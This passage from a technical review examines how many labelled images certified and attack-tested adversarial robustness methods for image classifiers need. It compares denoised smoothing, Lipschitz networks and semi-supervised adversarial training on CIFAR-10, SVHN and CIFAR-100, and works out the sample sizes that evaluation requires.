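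With generated images added to the training data, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.05% for the best network tested, which used Xu and colleagues' design. At the harder ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best network's certified accuracy rose from 36.5% to 41.8%, although part of that gain made up for removing a regulariser that had helped when there were only real images. Ten million generated images were rarely much better than one million.

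None of this reduces the number of labels needed. Each generated image needs a label for training, which can come from a generator trained to produce images of a requested class or from a classifier that labels the image afterwards. On CIFAR-10, both methods rely on the original 50,000 labels. Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images helped most when a network's accuracy was far higher on its training data than on test data, which suggests that the images mainly prevent the network from memorising its training set. It is an open question whether generated images would help certified accuracy in the same way if both the generator and the classifier had only 4,000 labels.

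The strongest recent results for Lipschitz networks also rely on generated images. In *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a network with 256 million parameters certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255 without generated images and 79.2% with them. At 108/255, the share rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. With generated images, a network twice as large reached 81.7% at 36/255. Without them, enlarging the network further had lowered its certified accuracy because it overfitted the 50,000 real images.

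These networks may depend indirectly on a much larger dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes an earlier model with 78.1% certified accuracy that was trained on a million generated images. Its developers had filtered those images using a model trained on 940 million images. Hu and colleagues list the same 78.1% for an earlier network trained with generated data, and they took their own generated images from previous work, so their images probably went through the same filter. If so, the networks' label count should include any human labelling that went into the 940 million images, as well as CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels.

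On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest network, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 when trained without generated data. A separately trained version certified 22.4% at a radius of 1. Both used all of ImageNet's labels.

### Pre-trained classifiers and denoisers

Smoothing can also use classifiers that were not trained to be robust. These usually fail on very noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise before each vote, so the classifier needed no retraining.

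Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser because such models are trained to remove noise. They matched the noise level to the corresponding step of the diffusion process and ran the denoiser once for each noisy copy. Running the full process, which removes the noise gradually over many steps, was slower and made the classifier less accurate, perhaps because the denoiser then adds details that were not in the original.

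This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods. At a radius of 1, it certified 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, it certified 63.0% at 0.5, or 65.5% after some fine-tuning. The title's "for free" refers to the training, since both networks already existed. The CIFAR-10 classifier had still needed many labels, because it was trained on ImageNet-21k's roughly 14 million labelled images before CIFAR-10's 50,000.

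The denoiser for ImageNet, however, used no class labels. This is close to what the original split of the robust risk suggests, that stability comes from unlabelled images and labels are needed only for ordinary accuracy. A developer could combine such a denoiser with a classifier trained on a few thousand labels, using the best available semi-supervised method. The certified accuracy of the combination would be a fairly direct test of how many more labels robustness needs than ordinary accuracy does. Carlini and colleagues did not run this test, and no later study seems to have done so.

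More recent work has focused on improving denoised smoothing. A denoiser sometimes produces a clear picture of the wrong object, and *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to exclude such pictures from fine-tuning. This gave the best certified accuracy among denoised smoothing methods at the time, at every radius tested. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes models pre-trained on ImageNet with a contrastive method. Contrastive methods usually learn by comparing different versions of the same image, which requires no labels, so such a model would be a good starting point for an experiment with few labels.

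The table lists where the labels came from in the main results. The radii differ, so the accuracies are not a ranking.

| Model | Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Labels used directly | Labels used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | SVHN, 0.435 | 69.7% | 73,000 | None known |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.435 | 63.8% | 50,000 | The same 50,000, in the image filter |
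| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.435 | Roughly 59% | 8,000 | Another 42,000, in the image filter |
| Salman and colleagues, with unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63% | 50,000 | The same 50,000, in the image filter |
| Altstidl and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 69.05% | 50,000 | None known |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 81.7% | 50,000 | Probably a filter trained on 940 million images |
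| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5% | 50,000 | About 14 million, in pre-training |

The only result with fewer than 50,000 direct labels also relied on the other 42,000 CIFAR-10 labels, through the image filter. The table therefore has no certified result for a model that used only 8,000 labels.

### Labels for checking the finished model

Turning certified accuracy into a risk guarantee requires test labels that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true certified error exceeds the error measured on n fresh images by more than t with probability at most δ if

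n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

At 95% confidence, this gives about 15,000 labels for a margin of 1 percentage point, about 3,750 for 2 points and 600 for 5 points. These numbers do not depend on the network's size, the number of classes or the training method. If training used only 2,000 labels, checking the model to within 2 points would take almost twice as many labels as training it.

Many published figures have wider margins than their decimal places suggest. Carlini and colleagues tested their ImageNet model on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of 3.9 points, so their 71.1% supports a guarantee of about 67%. With smoothing, each certificate also has a small chance of being false, which adds another 0.1 points to the margin at the usual confidence level of 99.9% per image.

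The labels must also be ones the developer did not use to choose the model. Salman and colleagues reported the best model at each radius from a grid of up to 640 combinations of settings. Picking the best of 640 models on the same test images means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(640/δ), which widens the margin for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images from 1.2 points to 2.2. A developer could avoid the wider margin by choosing the model on one set of labelled images and measuring it on another.

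Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. An exact binomial interval, which smoothing already uses for its vote counts, is tighter at lower error rates. For a model with a certified error of about 18%, such as Hu and colleagues' best model on CIFAR-10, about 1,100 labels would be enough for a margin of 2 points.

Unlabelled images can reduce the number further, because checking whether a prediction has a certificate does not require its label. Suppose a Lipschitz network certifies 84% of a pool of fresh images so large that sampling error is negligible. The developer then labels a random 300 of the certified images and finds that 9 of the predictions are wrong. With 95% confidence, at most 5.2% of all certified predictions are wrong. Counting every uncertified image as an error, the robust risk is at most

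16% + 84% × 5.2% = 20.4%

The best estimate is 18.5%, so 300 labels give a margin of just under 2 points.

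## How few labels attack-tested methods have managed with

Most research on robust training with few labels reports accuracy under attack, which is not a certificate because a stronger attack could lower it. On CIFAR-10, several methods that use 4,000 labels or fewer now come within about a percentage point of the accuracy that the same paper reports with all 50,000 labels.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of training method. Uesato and colleagues ran three attacks on their strongest CIFAR-10 model, all limited to perturbations of 8/255. The model's accuracy was 63.7% under 20 steps of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. It was 61.1% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a similar attack run for 200 steps from 20 random starting points, and 56.3% under MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class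 in turn.

The gap is wider when training causes gradient masking, meaning the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) cites ARMOURED, an earlier low-label method that kept 55.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD but only 35.2% under AutoAttack. The paper's own method kept 52.4% under PGD and 47.4% under AutoAttack.

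### Two kinds of target for unlabelled images

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered image. This requires a target, which unlabelled images lack. Uesato and colleagues tried two substitutes in a method they call unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). One is the model's own current prediction on the unaltered image, called an online target, so training penalises only changes in the prediction. The other is a pseudo-label from an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images, called a fixed target. They got their best results from UAT++, which combines the two.

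Training with online targets can fail because a model that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable. When Uesato and colleagues let training adjust the targets along with the predictions, and used no pseudo-labels, the model learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Holding the targets constant within each training step solved the problem.

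The main experiment used 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and up to 32,000 unlabelled images from the same training set. The SVHN experiment used 1,000 labels and up to 60,000 unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy under 20-step FGSM, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
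| With unlabelled images, online targets | About 45% | About 83% |
| With unlabelled images, UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On SVHN, stability alone provided most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labels were also important.

Uesato and colleagues write that UAT++ captured 97.6% of the improvement that true labels would have brought on CIFAR-10, and 97.9% on SVHN. Those percentages appear to be ratios of the final accuracies (54.1% to 55.5%, and 84.4% to 86.2%). As a share of the improvement over using labelled images alone, UAT++ captured about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

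The source of the unlabelled images mattered more than the missing labels. Accuracy under the same attack fell from 54.1% to 48.6% when the 32,000 images came from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10. As in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, the filter for the web images relied on CIFAR-10's full set of labels.

### What a model learns from a wrong pseudo-label

Uesato and colleagues also tested how accurate the pseudo-labels have to be. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 images in half and used the first half to train the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels. In the second half, 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels. To introduce errors, they either trained the classifier on fewer images, from 20,000 down to 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%, or replaced labels at random with incorrect ones.

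When the label errors were random, accuracy under 20-step FGSM hardly changed as the error rate rose from 1% to 20%. With half of the labels wrong, it was still 8.0 points higher than that of the best method without unlabelled data. When the errors were the classifier's own, accuracy hardly changed between error rates of 7% and 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points higher than that method's.

Ordinary training, without an adversary, was much more sensitive to errors in the classifier's pseudo-labels. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.78 points for every extra point of error. At that rate, raising the error from 7% to 48% would lower accuracy by about 32 points.

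A wrong pseudo-label does less harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training because the model still learns something useful from the example. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog". Ordinary training teaches the model only the wrong answer, while adversarial training also teaches it to keep its answer constant when someone perturbs the photograph, which is right whatever the photograph shows. This helps because most of the robust error in these models comes from unstable predictions.

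Every model in this experiment also trained on 4,000 true labels, so the experiment does not show that 500 labels are enough. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, ran UAT++ with fewer labels throughout. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its accuracy under PGD was 50.4%. With 500, that fell to 30.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 70.8% to 41.9%.

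### Using the unlabelled images earlier

UAT++ fails at 500 labels partly because the classifier that produces its pseudo-labels is not trained on the unlabelled images. Jiang and colleagues first pre-trained the network on all the images without labels. They used contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns to give similar representations to two differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image. They added a second pair of copies, which an attack had altered to make their representations as different as possible.

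They then trained one copy of the pre-trained network on the labelled images in the ordinary way to produce pseudo-labels, and another adversarially on the whole dataset. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, this gave 75.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 50.7% under PGD, 20 points above UAT++. With 5,000 labels, the figures rose only to 76.7% and 51.1%.

With all 50,000 labels, the same pre-training gave 52.8% accuracy under PGD, while a network with no pre-training reached 49.4%. So 500 labels with pre-training did better under attack than 50,000 without it, although accuracy on unaltered images was about four points lower. The type of pre-training also mattered, as an earlier method called Selfie reached only 37.8% under PGD with 500 labels.

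*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning (2020)* describes adversarial training without class labels, with robust accuracy comparable to supervised methods. Naming the classes would still require some labels.

Yang and colleagues improved the pseudo-labels instead. They trained the pseudo-labelling network, or teacher, with a semi-supervised method called FixMatch. The teacher predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image and, if it is confident enough, is trained to give a heavily altered copy the same label. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the teacher classified 95.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 81.8% for a network trained only on the labelled images.

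Replacing the teacher also improved older methods, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 49.3% for robust self-training and from 46.5% to 48.5% for UAT++. Yang and colleagues' full method reached 51.7%. Part of its advantage came from soft pseudo-labels, since switching to hard ones lowered its accuracy to 50.0%.

### Weighting the unstable images

The rest of Yang and colleagues' method comes from two upper bounds on the robust risk. Let U(x) be 1 if an allowed perturbation can change the prediction at x, and 0 otherwise, and let z be an altered image at which the prediction changes. Then

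robust risk ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + E[ U(x) · P( y ≠ f(z) | x ) ]

robust risk ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + E[ U(x) · P( y = f(x) | x ) ]

The simpler inequality at the start of this reference counts every unstable image in full, whereas these bounds count one only to the extent that its altered prediction is likely to be wrong, or its original prediction likely to be right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the classifier gets 80 wrong and is unstable on 240, including 190 that it gets right. The simpler inequality gives 8% + 24% = 32%. The bound based on the original prediction gives 8% + 19% = 27%, which is the exact robust error. This bound is always an equality because it splits robust error exactly into standard error and boundary error, with the label averaged out. The bound based on the altered prediction lies between the two. If the perturbation corrects the prediction on 10 of the 50 images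 that are both wrong and unstable, this bound gives 8% + 23% = 31%.

Although Yang and colleagues say that the second term of each bound does not depend on label information, it requires the probability of each label given the image, though not the image's actual label. That probability is unknown, so they substitute the teacher's predicted probabilities. They also replace U(x) with a measure of how much a PGD attack changes the student's predictions. After these changes, the training objective is no longer an upper bound on the robust risk, so it provides no guarantee.

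Training penalises instability more heavily on images where the student agrees with the teacher before the attack but disagrees afterwards. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, this weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.9% to 50.8%.

With 4,000 labels, Yang and colleagues reached 51.7% under AutoAttack, equal to the result of TRADES, a standard supervised method, with all 50,000. They conclude that 8% of the labels is enough to match supervised training. However, they reached 53.9% with a stronger supervised method, which combined their own weighting, every label, and a technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

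### Changing the attack used in training

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, adjust the strength of the training attack for each image. They first find an ordinary adversarial example, then search the straight line between it and the original image. They look for the furthest point where the top class scores no more than a small margin above the label, or the soft pseudo-label. Images near the decision boundary therefore get weaker perturbations. The overall perturbation limit also changes during training, rising to 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and then dropping back to 8/255.

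The margin keeps the training examples from being too weak. Ye and colleagues tested an earlier supervised method whose perturbations only just cross the boundary. That method kept 66.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 16.8% under AutoAttack.

With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, their method reached 51.2% under AutoAttack. Robust self-training, the 2019 method, reached 50.7% when they gave it a FixMatch teacher. TRADES with all 50,000 labels reached 50.6% in their tests. With better pseudo-labels, the 2019 method therefore already matched fully supervised TRADES, and the new training attack added about half a point.

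Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, also changed the training attack. Their attack alters an image both to change the model's prediction and to push the image's internal representation away from those of other images the model puts in the same class. They argue that ordinary attacks leave some fragile features untouched, so the model keeps relying on them.

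With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the researchers reached 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.9% with all the labels. Here too, the pseudo-labels mattered more than the attack used in training. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 48.0% when a classifier trained only on the labelled images supplied the pseudo-labels. It fell only to 51.2% when the researchers kept the better pseudo-labels but used a simpler contrastive term in the training attack.

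The same paper includes a theorem with an error term that shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, but the theorem is not a valid risk guarantee. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the trained classifier as if the researchers had chosen it before seeing the data, so it leaves out the complexity term that such a bound needs.

### Avoiding pseudo-labels, or using fewer of them

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels* (Wu, Vazelhes and Gu, 2023) avoids pseudo-labels by training to maximise the AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The method treats each unlabelled example as both a positive and a negative.

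When there is no adversary, a learner can maximise the AUC without guessing any labels or knowing the fraction π of unlabelled examples that are positive. Ignoring ties, a labelled positive outranks a random unlabelled example with probability π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC, and a random unlabelled example outranks a labelled negative with probability π·AUC + (1 − π)/2. These probabilities sum to AUC + 1/2 whatever π is, so maximising the sum maximises the AUC. With an adversary, the identity is no longer exact, because the adversary raises an unlabelled example's score in one comparison and lowers it in the other. Wu and colleagues report better results than existing methods against several attacks. However, a high AUC does not determine where to set the threshold between the classes, so choosing one still takes some labels.

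*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reduces the unlabelled data but keeps every label. It clusters the unlabelled images by their internal representations, then favours images almost equally close to two cluster centres, since these probably lie near the decision boundary. It also includes some other images to prevent overfitting.

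On CIFAR-10, training with all 50,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled web images gave 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using only a fifth of the web images gave 57.8% when borderline images were selected and 54.2% when the fifth was random. Selection thus raised the supervision ratio from 9% to 33% while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, selecting borderline images to meet a minimum supervision ratio violates the theorem's assumption that labels are missing at random.

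Ghosh and colleagues also tested the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained on 80% of their 852 labelled images, plus several thousand unlabelled ones from another source. Robust accuracy, apparently under PGD, was 58% with all the unlabelled images and 56% with a selected tenth of them. Neither result is far above the 50% that a constant answer would score, since the two classes were equally common. With about 170 test images, the standard error is almost 4 points, so the difference between the two results means little.

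### The results side by side

The table's last column gives the same paper's robust accuracy under the same attack with every training label. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 except in Uesato and colleagues' SVHN result, where it is 0.01. A dash marks a figure the paper does not report.

| Method and year | Dataset | Labels (share of training images) | Unlabelled images | Attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with all labels |
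|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 (11%) | 32,000 | FGSM, 20 steps | – | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2019 | SVHN | 1,000 (1.6%) | 60,000 | FGSM, 20 steps | – | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 49,500 | PGD | 75.7% | 50.7% | 52.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | 45,000 | PGD | 76.7% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
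| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 49,500 | AutoAttack | 82.9% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 (8%) | 46,000 | AutoAttack | 84.6% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | SVHN | 100 (0.14%) | 73,157 | AutoAttack | 80.1% | 48.7% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-100 | 4,000 (8%) | 46,000 | AutoAttack | 54.3% | 25.6% | – |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 (8%) | 46,000 | AutoAttack | 83.3% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
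| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | SVHN | 1,000 (1.4%) | 72,257 | AutoAttack | 91.4% | 49.8% | – |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-100 | 4,000 (8%) | 46,000 | AutoAttack | 50.7% | 26.4% | – |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 (8%) | 46,000 | AutoAttack | 80.9% | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025 | CIFAR-100 | 10,000 (20%) | 40,000 | AutoAttack | 55.1% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025 | ImageNet32-100 | 10,000 (8%) | 116,100 | AutoAttack | 34.6% | 7.3% | – |
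| Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 (33%) | 100,000 | AutoAttack | 88.7% | 57.8% | 49.2%, without unlabelled images |

Comparisons within a row are fairly safe, but the rows cannot be ranked against each other, even where the attack is the same, because other details of the tests also matter a lot. For example, the accuracy of robust self-training with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels under AutoAttack is 42.9% in Zhang, Wu and Yang's tests, 46.7% or 49.3% in Yang and colleagues' (depending on the teacher) and 50.7% in Ye and colleagues'. This range of almost 8 points is several times the gap between the newest methods. The networks also differ in size, from the small ResNet-18 that Jiang and colleagues used to the much larger WideResNet-28-10 that Zhang, Wu and Yang used.

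Repeating a method with the same type of network doesn't always reproduce its result. Yang and colleagues report 50.8% under AutoAttack for their method on SVHN with 1,000 labels, but Ye and colleagues got 45.0% when they repeated it, with a standard deviation of more than 4 points across three runs. Yang and colleagues also report both 70.0% and 72.5% under AutoAttack for what seems to be the same experiment on STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset.

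### Where more labels stop helping

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rises little beyond 500 labels. Yang and colleagues report 50.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with 500 labels, 51.7% with 4,000, 51.9% with 6,000 and 52.0% with all 50,000. Jiang and colleagues' results under PGD also change little between 500 and 5,000 labels, though using all the labels adds almost two more points.

Training on SVHN can work with even fewer labels. When Yang and colleagues cut the labels from 1,000 to 100, or about ten per digit, their model's accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.8% to 48.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell much further, from 91.9% to 80.1%. Attacks would probably have succeeded on many of the newly misclassified images even with 1,000 labels.

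Accuracy depends much more on the number of labels for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues cut the labels from 4,000 to 2,000, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.6% to 16.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.3% to 33.7%. Both measures improved as they increased the number of labels from 4,000 to 15,000.

Zhang, Wu and Yang found the same contrast. They came within 0.7 points of their fully labelled result under AutoAttack with 8% of the labels on CIFAR-10, but were still 5.6 points short with 20% of the labels on CIFAR-100. So a proportion or total number of labels that is enough on one dataset may not be enough on another. The same is true of labels per class, since 50 per class were nearly enough for Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but 100 per class were not enough for Zhang, Wu and Yang on CIFAR-100.

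Pseudo-label accuracy explains these results better. With 4,000 labels, Yang and colleagues' FixMatch teacher was 95.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 64.8% accurate on CIFAR-100. A developer with a new dataset could train the teacher first and measure its accuracy on held-out labels. If that accuracy is well below what full supervision would achieve, more labels will probably help the robust model too.

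### What goes wrong with very few labels

The label-noise experiment understates the harm of pseudo-label errors when labels are very scarce. If 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, 80% of the labels in each class are still right, and the model can learn the majority answer. But a teacher trained on only a few labelled examples might swap two classes completely, labelling every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The error rate is still 20%, but the model now learns the wrong answer for both classes. Its predictions for them may be stable, but they will be wrong with or without an attack.

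Uesato and colleagues' results suggest this. The advantage over methods without unlabelled data was smaller with a 48% error rate from a real classifier than with a 50% rate of random errors (6.3 points against 8.0). In both cases, the model also had about 400 true labels per class to correct it. With 500 labels in total, it would have only about 50 per class.

Yang and colleagues' weighting offers little protection against a teacher that is confidently wrong. It puts the most weight on images where the student agrees with the teacher before the attack and disagrees afterwards, even if the label they agreed on was wrong. The average accuracies in the table can also hide such failures, because a model with 80% accuracy could be getting 80% of every class right, or all of eight classes and none of the other two.

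Choosing the labelled images at random also risks leaving out whole classes. A set of 500 randomly chosen labels from CIFAR-100 would miss at least one of the 100 classes about half the time, and the model could not name a missing class. Labelling the same number of images from each class avoids this on a benchmark, but a developer with truly unlabelled data doesn't know which images belong to which class.

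### Labels used for tuning

Many low-label results also depend on labels outside the training count. Uesato and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule on their 10,000 labelled validation images, so their CIFAR-10 experiment used 14,000 labels before the final test. Yang and colleagues write in one place that they chose the model with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set. If they used the test set, the reported accuracy is probably slightly too high.

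Zhang, Wu and Yang set aside 20% of their labelled training data for validation, or 800 images on CIFAR-10. This is closer to what a developer with few labels would have to do. Their 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore the best evidence here that about 4,000 labels can cover both training and tuning on that dataset.

The same approach would be difficult with 500 labels, because setting aside 20% for validation would give only 100 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be 5 points. Comparing two models on the same images reduces the noise somewhat, but the recent methods often differ by less than a point. A developer could not reliably choose between them, and would probably have to copy settings that other researchers had tuned with thousands of labels.
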